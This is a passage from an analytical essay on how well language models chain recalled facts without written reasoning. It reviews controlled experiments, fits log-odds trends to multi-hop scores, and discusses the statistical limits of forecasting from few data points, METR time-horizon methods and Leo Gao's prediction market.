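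Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, all four scored at chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that the two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a randomly chosen one. They then added a training signal that pushed Llama's internal state at layer 10 of 32 towards the bridge entity. The model learned to produce the bridge entity there on the training questions but not on new ones, and the 2-hop score did not improve.

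Putting both facts in the same training document raised the score above chance. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model then learned to predict the city directly from the first person, which is the memorised link that SOCRATES is designed to exclude. When they placed facts about ten other trios between the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the model still gave the right answers slightly higher probability than random ones. This supports the concern that the SOCRATES filter removes too much, because two entities can share a document without the model learning a usable link between them.

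Models did compose two separately learned facts when only one of them was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked who created her favorite language. The model knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 such sets of facts, it recalled the new fact more than 99% of the time and the old one about 65% of the time, and it answered about 20% of the 2-hop questions. Adjusting for the old facts it didn't know gives a composability of roughly 31% (20 / 65). Since no text could have linked Nadia to Odersky, this is the cleanest evidence that a language model can chain two facts in a forward pass.

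This result covers only one small model, though, so it doesn't show a trend. Repeating the experiment on successive models would give a curve with no memorised links, but differences in fine-tuning could distort it. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini on the invented facts even with written reasoning, and Balesni and colleagues suspect OpenAI's fine-tuning service was the cause. A decline between two generations could therefore come from how a company lets customers fine-tune its models.

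Karmim and colleagues avoided fine-tuned knowledge by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training texts also included facts that spanned two steps, such as the birthday of a person's friend. For the other group, they included only single facts. After a final round of training on questions, models with the GPT-2 architecture answered at least 83% of single-fact questions about the first group correctly. For the second group, they answered 75% to 97% correctly in six of the nine training formats and 37% to 48% in the other three. Their best score on new 2-hop questions was 76% for the first group but only 2% for the second, even in the formats where the models answered single-fact questions well. Increasing the model from 124 million to 774 million parameters left the 2-hop score at 1%.

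The 76% may come partly from memorised links, because some of the training texts stated a person's 2-hop fact without naming the friend, which connects the person directly to the answer. Karmim and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as associations specific to particular people rather than a general skill of joining facts. They also leave open whether related facts that occur together naturally in long documents could have the same effect as their two-step texts. If so, scores on real facts would rise as training data grew, even for questions whose first and last entities never appeared together, because more of the individual facts would have occurred in chains.

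Under these strictest controls the curve is flat and close to zero, from 124 million parameters up to GPT-4o. This is not reliable evidence of the trend's true shape. Balesni and colleagues warn about spurious failures as well as spurious successes, since training on a few hundred invented facts is very unlike how models acquire their ordinary knowledge. The 20% result shows that tests with invented facts can miss an ability that a model has.

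### The controls behind the recent rise

The steep part of the curve comes from the January 2026 test, where scores on 2-hop questions rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt relies on the design of the questions to exclude shortcuts and describes no check against a corpus. With this design, models are unlikely to have memorised links between the two ends of a chain, because few texts would mention both Tesla's age at death and the 1986 Nobel laureate in literature, let alone connect them.

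The design guards better against memorising a whole chain than against memorising part of one. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a 3-hop question about the day of the month on which the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of lanthanum) was born. Lanthanum is element 57, Albert Camus won in 1957, and he was born on 7 November. Short biographies of Camus give both the year of his prize and his date of birth, so a model could have memorised a link from the prize year to the 7 and needed only two lookups instead of three. Six of the ten correct 3-hop answers that Greenblatt published involve going from a prize year through the winner to a day or year of birth, so such links could account for some of them. *ImplicitHop* is stricter because it excludes chains in which a direct Wikidata link would let a model skip a step, though a text can also connect two entities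 that Wikidata doesn't.

Public test questions can also become shortcuts over time. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao set up a prediction market on whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. On newly generated questions of the same kind, they scored 85.1% and 91.5%. A harder question from Gao asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in 80% of attempts with filler tokens, compared with 36.0% on newly generated questions of that type.

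Greenblatt thinks that Gemini was lucky or that Gao's harder question was easier than most, since the number of faces on a cube is small and familiar. The questions had also been online for almost three years, so a model could have seen them with their answers. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got the harder one wrong in all 128 attempts, which is evidence that at least those models hadn't simply memorized the answer. To keep the generated questions out of training data, Greenblatt removed them from the published code for these experiments and asked readers not to post them.

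Three features of the January results suggest that memorised links don't explain most of the rise. Filler tokens raised the strongest models' scores, but extra computation would help little if a model had simply memorised the answer. Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Opus 4, which would be odd if scores mainly reflected how much text a model had seen. The starting point of the curve also looks about right, since GPT-4's 9.7% is close to the 5.7% that GPT-4o scored on the year questions in SOCRATES. Those questions also pass through a number, and Yang and colleagues did check them against a corpus. The comparison is rough because the models and scores differ, but it makes it unlikely that shortcuts inflated the early scores by much. If shortcuts have distorted the curve, they have probably made it too steep by raising the latest models' scores.

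No known series of scores on corpus-checked questions covers the rise of 2025 and 2026. SOCRATES scores appear to be available only for models from 2024 and earlier. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. But those benchmarks range from mathematics and coding to agent tasks, so a rise across them can't show how much better models have become at joining recalled facts.

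Running the SOCRATES year questions on GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro would be a direct test. If the score rose from 5.7% to near the January figures, memorised links between first and last entities would be an unlikely cause of the trend. If it stayed in single digits, the trend would depend on something particular to the January questions. The test has become less reliable since 2024, because the newer models have trained on documents that Yang and colleagues could not have searched, possibly including copies of SOCRATES itself.

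## What can a curve fitted to so few points predict?

The January test has 2-hop scores for three models. The researcher who ran it expects the improvement to continue but published no fitted curve, so anyone who wants a predicted score for a later date has to work it out from those three. The simplest way is to draw a line between the scores of the oldest and the best models and extend it.

### Two points and two kinds of line

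GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 9.7% on 2-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro, released 2.68 years later in November 2025, scored 60%, a rise of about 19 percentage points a year. A straight line through the two scores reaches 75% in early September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The line passes 100% in January 2028 and, extended backwards, falls below zero in September 2022, so a straight line can't describe the trend for long.

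Log-odds avoid this problem. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, negative below that, and unlimited in both directions. GPT-4's 9.7% becomes ln(0.097 / 0.903) = −2.23, and Gemini 3 Pro's 60% becomes ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. The difference of 2.64 over 2.68 years is a slope of 0.98 a year, so the odds of a right answer multiply by about 2.7 each year. Early September 2026 is 0.79 years after Gemini's release, so the log-odds would then be 0.41 + 0.98 × 0.79 = 1.18, which converts back to a score of 1 / (1 + e^−1.18), or about 77%.

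For 3-hop questions, where the scores were 3.9% and 34%, the same steps give a slope of 0.95 a year and a forecast of 52%.

| Projection from GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro | September 2026 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-hop, straight line | 75% | 100% |
| 2-hop, log-odds | 77% | 92% |
| 3-hop, straight line | 43% | 58% |
| 3-hop, log-odds | 52% | 80% |

For 2-hop questions, the choice between a straight line and a log-odds line hardly matters in the short run, because a log-odds line converted back to percentages is nearly straight around 50%. The 3-hop score is still on the lower part of its curve, where the log-odds line gets steeper, so the two forecasts are 9 points apart after ten months and 22 points apart by January 2028. Both lines pass exactly through the existing scores, so those scores can't show which forecast is right.

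The true ceiling is also a little under 100%, since Opus 4.5 solved 96.8% of the chains even with written reasoning. A log-odds curve that levels off at 96.8% gives 90% for January 2028 instead of 92%.

### The same method in the summer of 2025

A forecaster in the summer of 2025 would have had only GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 and scored 31%. The log-odds slope between them is 0.65 a year, which predicts about 38% for November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, scored 60%, which the line doesn't reach until March 2027. The 3-hop forecast was worse, at 8% against a measured 34%.

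The same forecast was too high for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in the same month as Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31%. The method therefore underestimated Gemini 3 Pro by 22 points and overestimated Opus 4.5 by at least 7.

The forecast for September 2026 depends just as much on which scores go into it. All the forecasts in this table are for 2-hop questions and use log-odds.

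| Scores used | Slope per year | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 0.98 | 77% |
| GPT-4 and Opus 4 | 0.65 | 51% |
| Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro | 2.45 | 91% |
| GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro without filler | 0.77 | 61% |
| Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, better-known facts | 0.08 | 55% |
| All three models, best-fitting line | 0.88 | 68% |

The third and fifth rows compare the same two models on two sets of questions, and the slopes differ by a factor of 30.

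A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it gives no estimate of the error. Three points leave one degree of freedom for estimating it. The best-fitting line through all three models runs above Opus 4 and below Gemini 3 Pro, and the usual formula for a 95% interval gives a slope of 0.88 ± 3.5 a year. The interval for the September 2026 score runs from under 0.1% to over 99.9%. The formula assumes that the models scatter randomly around a straight trend, which is doubtful here, but more realistic assumptions would not make three points enough for a useful prediction.

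Testing each model on more questions wouldn't reduce the uncertainty much. If each score came from 300 questions, the standard error of GPT-4's 9.7% would be 1.7 points, and an error of that size would move the slope by about 0.07. Most of the uncertainty comes from differences between developers' models, and measuring those differences requires scores from more models. The January charts include other models, and the code is public, so somebody could rerun the test to recover the missing scores.

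Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curve shapes on four measures of AI capability. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, fitted each shape to the early models, measured the error on the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. Each fit used at least four or five points, which is more than the January series has in total. Even so, several shapes did about equally well on any single measure, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On three of the four measures, two separate lines described the data best, with a jump and a slope two to three times steeper once companies began to release reasoning models, a change that a single line fitted to the earlier models would have missed.

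### Record-holders and dates

Choosing GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro also means choosing models that did well. Suppose five successive models score 30%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 30%. A line fitted to all five is flat, but a line through the record-holders, the first and third models, rises by 5 points per release. Records can only go up, so a series of records rises even when the scores vary at random. Records are the right data for forecasting the best available model's score, but some of their rise comes from chance, and the forecast doesn't apply to the next model from any particular company.

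Epoch AI checked for this by preparing its data in four ways, including one that used all the main numbered releases from three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. Three models are too few for such a check.

A single late record can change a fitted trend a lot, as happened with Anthropic's figures from the spring of 2026. The company fitted a trend to its models' scores on a version of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old line. If the trend is allowed to bend at Opus 4.5, growth after the bend is 1.86 times as fast as before. If it bends one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth is 4.28 times as fast. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about one point above the old line. Gemini 3 Pro is in the same position in the 2-hop series as Mythos Preview was in Anthropic's, but no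 later model has been scored on the same multi-hop questions to show whether it was an outlier.

Release date is a poor horizontal axis for this series, because two models released in November 2025 scored 60% and below 31%. An index of general capability wouldn't obviously do better. Opus 4.5 is stronger than Opus 4 on most work but worse at forward-pass multi-hop recall. Redwood Research attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out, so a model's score on a general index can rise quickly without the model getting any better at joining facts in a forward pass.

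### From two hops to ten

Another option is to extrapolate over chain length instead of time. The squaring rule that links the 2-hop and 3-hop scores extends to any length. If a model knows the facts and each link after the first succeeds independently with probability c, the model answers a fraction cⁿ⁻¹ of n-hop questions correctly, so one score is enough to predict the rest.

The rule's predictions were within 3 percentage points of the 3-hop scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4. From GPT-4's 9.7%, the rule predicts about 1%. GPT-4 scored 3.9%, and lucky guesses could explain the difference. Only Gemini's score was far enough above the guessing rate to be a real test of the rule.

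The rule fails on 4-hop questions, where Gemini 3 Pro scored near chance instead of the predicted 22%. Estimating the success rate from the step between 2 and 3 hops (34 / 60, or 57%) only lowers the prediction to 19%. The rule also predicts scores that are too high for Detkov and colleagues' Wikidata chains, even though they counted only chains whose facts the models knew. A model that composes 64% of 2-hop chains, the best score they found, should compose 26% of 4-hop chains, but none of their models composed more than 12%.

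Differences between whole chains make the shortfall harder to explain, because they would normally raise the 4-hop score above the rule's prediction. If a model links half of the chains with c = 90% and the other half with c = 30%, its 2-hop score is 60%, the same as Gemini's. Its 4-hop score would be the average of 73% and 3%, or 38%, compared with the 22% that the rule gives for a uniform 60%.

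A more promising explanation is that the added link is harder than the average one. In all ten sample 4-hop questions that the January researcher published, the model has to turn either a person's day of birth or a state's number of counties into the input for another lookup. Of the ten 3-hop questions that Gemini 3 Pro is known to have got right, two use a county count in this way and none uses a birthday. So the rule is wrong to assume that the longer questions are the shorter ones with one more typical step. Twenty examples are too few to distinguish this explanation from a limit on the number of steps that fit into one pass.

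If the rule holds and the log-odds trend continues, models will be able to solve much longer chains. The chain length at which a model is right half the time is 1 + ln(0.5) / ln(c), which is 1.3 hops for GPT-4, 1.6 for Opus 4 and 2.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The projected 2-hop score of 77% for September 2026 gives 3.6 hops, and the 92% for January 2028 gives almost 10. When c is close to 1, each small gain in accuracy on short chains greatly lengthens the solvable chain, and the length grows nearly as fast as the odds, by about 2.7 times a year.

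The forecasts for 4-hop questions therefore disagree. The rule predicts 45% for September 2026, but the 4-hop scores themselves have been at or near chance for every model in the series, and extrapolating them predicts no improvement. The tests on GPT-6 Astra are a rough check. The rule predicts 59%, 45% and 34% for three, four and five hops, and Astra scored 100%, 70% and 62% on single questions of about those lengths. The questions were hand-picked and the test was different, but the results fit the rule's forecast much better than they fit a flat line at chance.

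### What a score at chance hides

A flat line at chance is weak evidence that nothing is changing. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many seemingly sudden jumps in ability as models grew came from all-or-nothing scoring, such as counting an answer only if every digit is right. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, or used enough questions to detect very low scores, the improvement looked gradual.

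A chain of lookups succeeds only if every lookup in it succeeds. If c rises steadily from 30% to 60% to 90%, the 2-hop score also rises steadily, but the 4-hop score goes from 3% to 22% to 73%. Guessing can produce scores of up to 5%, so the 3% is indistinguishable from no ability. A tester who looked only at 4-hop questions would see no progress and then a sudden jump.

The guessing floor also distorts the fits. The 3-hop slope of 0.95 a year depends on counting GPT-4's 3.9% as real ability, although guessing could reach 5%. If GPT-4 could chain three facts 1% of the time, which is about what the chain rule implies, the slope becomes 1.47 and the September 2026 forecast rises from 52% to 62%. If the true figure was 0.1%, the forecast is 76%. Measuring the newest model more carefully would not settle this, because the uncertainty comes from GPT-4, the oldest model.

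Sometimes a tester can detect ability that exact scoring misses. The January researcher also asked Gemini 3 Pro for the sum of six recalled numbers. About 75% of its answers were within 10 of the right total, although the median total was 288. Exact scoring would count most of these near misses as failures. Partial credit doesn't work for a question whose answer is a state motto, since no wrong motto is nearly right, but the probability that a model gives to the correct answer can serve the same purpose. Balesni and colleagues checked this probability in their experiments on invented facts and found that it was also at chance, so the failure they observed was real. Nobody appears to have published this check for the 4-hop questions in the January test.

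### How much the fitted curve matters

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has far more data than any multi-hop series and still finds that its results move with the method. It estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly software work and the models may reason in writing, so the numbers themselves don't concern multi-hop recall. The statistical problem is very similar, though. For each model, METR fits the curve

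p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)),

where p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the time horizon, β the steepness of the curve, and σ the function that turns log-odds back into a probability.

In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained a mistake in this procedure. The code had included a penalty on β² that made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model's 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the test, where few data constrain the curve, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The mistake had therefore made the newest values too high and the trend somewhat too steep.

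Other choices matter as much. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but METR found that this falls to 9 hours if we assume the model never fails tasks shorter than 15 minutes. A better record on easy tasks lowers the estimate because the curve no longer flattens to fit those failures. Similarly, the log-odds forecast of 2-hop accuracy for September 2026 would rise from 77% to 80% if GPT-4 had scored 5% instead of 9.7%, even with the newest model's score unchanged.

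Across reasonable curve shapes, the estimate for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the public tasks cut it by 40%, to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because of a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The choice of questions is also the main problem with the multi-hop trend, where changing the question set moved Opus 4's score from 31% to 52%.

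The METR curve that best predicted tasks left out of the fit used a single steepness for all models, so it is better to estimate fewer parameters when there is little data. The 2-hop and 3-hop slopes, 0.98 and 0.95, are close enough that one shared slope would be adequate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate as the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. A multi-hop test would likewise gain most from chains of the length at which the newest models are right perhaps a third to two thirds of the time.

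### A forecast with fourteen models

The closest thing to a proper forecast of reasoning without a chain of thought came from Redwood Research, which applied METR's method to benchmarks from many fields. The forecast used much more data than three scores, but it was out of date within months. It estimated that GPT-5.5, without a chain of thought, answers half of the questions that take a person about 3 minutes. That time had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Continuing the median trend gives about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

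In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* put Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The trend predicted about 4 minutes for the best model by then, or about 5 with the fastest doubling time in the interval. The interval described uncertainty about the average slope over seven years, and a single new model can fall far from the trend even when that slope is known quite accurately. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was also very uncertain, ranging from 0.84 to 62 minutes, so some of the jump may come from an error in the starting point.

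Astra's figure is also shaky. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve can't locate the point of 50% success if the model hardly ever fails. The usual fit gives 150 minutes. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra scores zero on them, lowers the estimate to 19 minutes, and leaving out the benchmarks with no variation gives 9 minutes.

A commenter on the post objected that the zeros are an assumption, and that Astra might plausibly solve about half of new tasks in the 2-to-4-hour range. The reply was that Astra does badly on some puzzles that take people much less time, such as KenKen number grids (15%), so it would surely fail some long tasks. That is true, but it doesn't show that Astra would fail all of them. The commenter concluded that Astra has no well-defined time horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.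 The data don't support a much stronger claim. A 2-hop test would have the same problem once models score above 90%.

### Leo Gao's forecast

Leo Gao's two questions about Euler's age at death came from a prediction that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. People could bet on the easier one, the sum with uranium's atomic number, in *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought by 2026?*

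The easier question required a model that was recognisably a transformer, wrote out no steps, and had not been trained or prompted with examples of this kind of fact-combining. Opus 4.5 met these conditions in November 2025, getting the sum right every time with no examples and no repeats. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both released in May 2025, needed either ten worked examples, which the rules forbid, or five repeats of the question, which they seem to allow. Gao was therefore wrong on the literal question, since a model met the conditions at least a month before the deadline.

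The models seem to fall short of the spirit of the question. Gao reserved the right to swap in a similar question, and an early claim of success shows why. One trader reported that Google's Gemini had answered correctly, but someone else soon found two equally easy facts that it could not add. When asked how reliable a model had to be, someone who was evidently Gao set the bar near 99%. The same person would accept 96% from a model whose knowledge and arithmetic implied 98%, but said that 70% would mean something was wrong. On newly generated sums, the best scores of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were 10 to 13 points below the 99% bar.

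Results on the harder question were more mixed. Gemini 3 Pro needed filler to succeed and was right only 20% of the time without it, and Opus 4.5 never got it right. The January researcher, who had bet the site's play money on yes, thinks both questions should resolve to yes. In September 2026, one of Gao's markets was still open at 68%, months after its deadline.

Gao's prediction was reasonable on the evidence of the time. The gap between knowing facts and combining them had stayed flat across the sizes of GPT-3, and extrapolating that trend meant continued failure. But scores near the minimum can stay flat while the underlying ability steadily improves. "Composing facts" also turned out to cover skills that improved at different speeds. By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 could usually add two recalled numbers but could rarely name the element with that atomic number.

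Gao's forecast, the line through GPT-4 and Opus 4, and the Redwood projection all turned out too low. Raising the next forecast to correct for this would be risky, because people mostly check forecasts when an impressive new model appears. Nobody would have called the 38% forecast too low after testing only Opus 4.5. It would be safer to write forecasts that are easier to grade. Gao was careful about which prompts to allow, but the test was a single question and the 99% bar appeared only in the comments. A forecast that named a set of new questions, a pass mark and a permitted prompt in advance would have had a clear result in January 2026.

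## What limits recall chains in today's transformers?

A trend is safer to project when forecasters know what causes it. If multi-hop scores have risen because models store more facts, the rise will end once models know nearly every fact in the test. If the scores depend on how often training texts join facts together, they can keep rising as long as developers find or make more such text. If models fail because they run out of layers, a wider model with the same number of layers will fail in much the same way. Several of these causes may act at once, but experiments have partly separated them.

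### More stored facts

Models recall more facts as they grow, and they do so fairly predictably. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. An automatic checker looked up each reference in bibliographic databases. It gave credit for every detail that matched a real publication, such as the title, authors or year, and took credit away for every detail that contradicted one. For the main analysis, Smith and colleagues used 16 models from four families, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, and fitted the curve

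quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 1, as in METR's curve. Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models. Within single families they explain 74% to 94%, although each family has only three to six models.

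In three of the four families, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 0.22 to 0.24 higher. Ten times as many publications on a topic added only about 0.08, so matching the gain from a tenfold larger model would take roughly 600 times as many publications.

Smith and colleagues motivate the curve by interference between facts. A network stores far more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap, and each one adds some noise when the model retrieves another. The model recalls a fact when the fact's signal exceeds this noise. A fact that appears often in the training text leaves a strong signal, and a larger network has less overlap. Smith and colleagues say that their data fit the curve but don't rule out other curves. References are also an unusual test, since the model chooses which ten to give and will tend to choose the ones it is most confident in.

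The curve flattens near the top, and Opus 4.5 already recalls nearly all the facts in the January test, answering 99.7% of the single hops correctly. If it combined them without any loss, it would answer about 98.8% of 4-hop questions correctly (0.997 to the fourth power), so missing facts lower its 4-hop accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

Filling gaps in a model's knowledge helps it answer multi-hop questions, but improving its ability to join facts helps more. Suppose a model knows each fact with probability q and joins each fact to the next with probability c. It then answers qⁿcⁿ⁻¹ of n-hop questions. With q at 90% and c at 60%, it gets 14% of 4-hop questions right. Perfect knowledge would raise that to 22%, while raising c to 80% with q still at 90% would raise it to 34%. In the GPT-3 family, Press and colleagues found that larger models knew more single facts but joined no larger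 share of those they knew.

Greater size could still improve chaining even after a model's single-fact score reaches 100%. A direct question gives the model a clean cue, such as the words "atomic number 86". In a chain, the cue for the second fact is an internal state the network has computed, which is probably less precise. The model might therefore recall a fact whose signal only just exceeds the noise when asked directly, but fail to recall it in a chain. If so, a larger model would chain better because the same facts would stand further above the noise. This is only a guess, since Smith and colleagues tested no chains. Opus 4's rise from 31% to 52% on better-known facts would fit it, but Gemini 3 Pro's slight fall on the same questions would not.

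### Adding facts and chaining them

The January researcher's sums of two recalled numbers help separate recall from chaining. A sum needs two facts, like a 2-hop question, but neither fact depends on the other, so the model can look them up in parallel.

Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right, but less than 31% of the 2-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of the sums and 60% of the 2-hop questions. Both tasks require recalling two facts, so most of the difference must come from the second lookup depending on the first in the 2-hop questions.

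When asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Opus 4.5 was right 7.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 36.0%, compared with 85.7% and 89.0% when asked for the sum alone. If the models found the sum equally often in both cases, Opus 4.5 turned about 9% of its correct sums into the right element and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%. These shares are rough because the two sets of questions used slightly different facts. Opus 4.5 can do the recall and the arithmetic, and it almost certainly knows which element has a given atomic number when the question states the number. But it usually fails at that last step when it has just computed the number and not written it down.

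Models are much better at adding two recalled facts than at chaining them, but parallel recall also gets harder as the list grows. Before seeing the results, the researcher guessed that models would get about half of the five-number sums right, and they did worse than that. Gemini 3 Pro's totals tended to be too low, especially for sums of three or four numbers, perhaps because it sometimes left one out.

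If this is the main obstacle, a larger model of the same design should improve at questions that need many independent facts before it improves at long chains. Extra width lets a network hold more partial results at once, but it doesn't add later layers to use them in.

### The second lookup

Yang and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their first 2024 paper, an early study of model size. They looked inside Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. They measured the two hops separately rather than scoring the answers.

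"Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?" tested the first hop by taking the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measuring how strongly it pointed to the name Stevie Wonder. Replacing the song with another, such as "Thriller", should weaken that signal. In the models' later layers it did so about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the rate rose clearly from the smallest model to the largest.

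For the second hop, Yang and colleagues changed the internal state so that it pointed more strongly to Stevie Wonder, and checked whether the model's prediction moved towards what it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, and the rate barely changed with model size. Both checks succeeded together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Results varied widely across prompt types, and up to 23% of the types showed both hops in more than 80% of cases. Yang and colleagues thought the flat trend in the second hop might point to a basic limitation of the architecture or of pretraining.

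Taken literally, this predicts that scores will rise with size and then level off. A better first hop gives the second hop more correct bridge entities to work with, but the score can't exceed the rate at which the model uses them. Khandelwal and Pavlick's results roughly fit this pattern, with joining improving with size in both the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, but by less at each step. But three sizes of a 2023 model are weak evidence for a ceiling, and the gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the element questions shows that some newer models are far better at the second lookup than others.

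In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues found that the bridge entity is identified late. This may explain the weak second hop, because the layers that hold the second fact may already have run by then. If so, a larger model could improve by identifying the bridge entity sooner, storing the second fact in later layers, or having more layers left once the bridge entity is identified.

### Successive layers or an early guess

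*Hopping Too Late* assumes that the model resolves the hops in order, from earlier to later layers. Liu and colleagues dispute this for longer chains, because in Llama 3 8B the answer to a four-hop question could become readable before the first bridge entity did.

One proposal is that the early layers already bring up possible final answers. For example, a question that ends by asking for an official language could make a few common languages likely before the model has worked out which country the question is about.

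To test whether these early associations affect the answer, Liu and colleagues replaced internal states at chosen positions and layers with damaged versions and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In the weaker model, GPT-J 6B, damage to the early layers at the last few words of the question did more harm than damage at the subject's name, and the harm grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the subject's name did much more harm. Liu and colleagues conclude that weaker models rely more on something like intuition, especially on harder questions.

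Their counts of right and wrong answers support the same conclusion. The questions come from MQuAKE, a public set of multi-hop questions about real facts. The shares below include only questions for which the model answered every single hop correctly.

| Model | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 44% | 27% | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 41% | 41% |

Llama 3 8B scores 41% at both three and four hops. If it made each join independently at its 2-hop rate, it would score about 35% at three hops and 21% at four. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, was at or near chance on the January test's 4-hop questions. A small model from 2024 is unlikely to chain better than that, so many of Llama's correct four-hop answers here probably came from associations between parts of the question and the answer. Liu and colleagues did not remove such shortcuts the way SOCRATES does.

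The reversed order is therefore weak evidence about how models chain facts when they have no shortcut. It also isn't universal. GPT-J showed the expected order on four-hop questions, with the first bridge entity becoming readable at the subject's name at layer 5.4 on average and the answer at the end of the question at layer 9.5, although this rests on only 42 correct answers. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to run larger models, so nobody knows whether the reversal persists in them.

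If models rely less on associations as they get stronger, scores on unfiltered questions are a poor guide to the trend in chaining ability. Older models would get most of their correct answers from associations and newer models would get most of theirs from chaining, so the total score could rise slowly while the ability to chain rose fast.

### How much training a longer chain needs

Networks trained from scratch on invented facts avoid the problem of associations, because the experimenter controls all their training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest, 12-layer version of GPT-2 on profiles of 500 invented people. Each profile listed 20 relations, such as the person's instructor or teacher. The training data also included questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with answers but no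 intermediate steps, and the test used combinations absent from training.

The network reached 99.9% accuracy when trained on 20,000 two-hop questions, half of all possible ones. With the same number of training questions, it scored 2.5% on three-hop questions and 2.0% on four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues then added questions until accuracy passed 80%.

| Chain | Possible questions | Questions needed | Needed if shorter chains come first |
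|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hops | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | – |
| 3 hops | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 hops | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

The third column grows tenfold with each hop. Yao and colleagues traced this to the number of possible combinations of relations, which grows 20-fold with each hop. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop chain, the original 20,000 questions were enough, although the network still had to make four lookups.

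The last column shows results from a curriculum in which the network learned two-hop questions first, then two- and three-hop questions together, and finally four-hop questions as well. Yao and colleagues found that the network learned to look up the first hop early in training and that later stages built on this. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped only modestly. The order of training therefore changed the amount of data needed for four-hop questions by a factor of 20, more than the factor of 10 between one chain length and the next in ordinary training.

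The network's score on four-hop questions rose abruptly: it was 4.0% with 400,000 training questions, 6.3% with a million and 100% with two million. A forecaster who saw only the scores up to a million would have predicted almost no progress from the next doubling. If something similar happens in large models, we can infer little from the chance-level four-hop scores in the January test about how close the next model is to succeeding.

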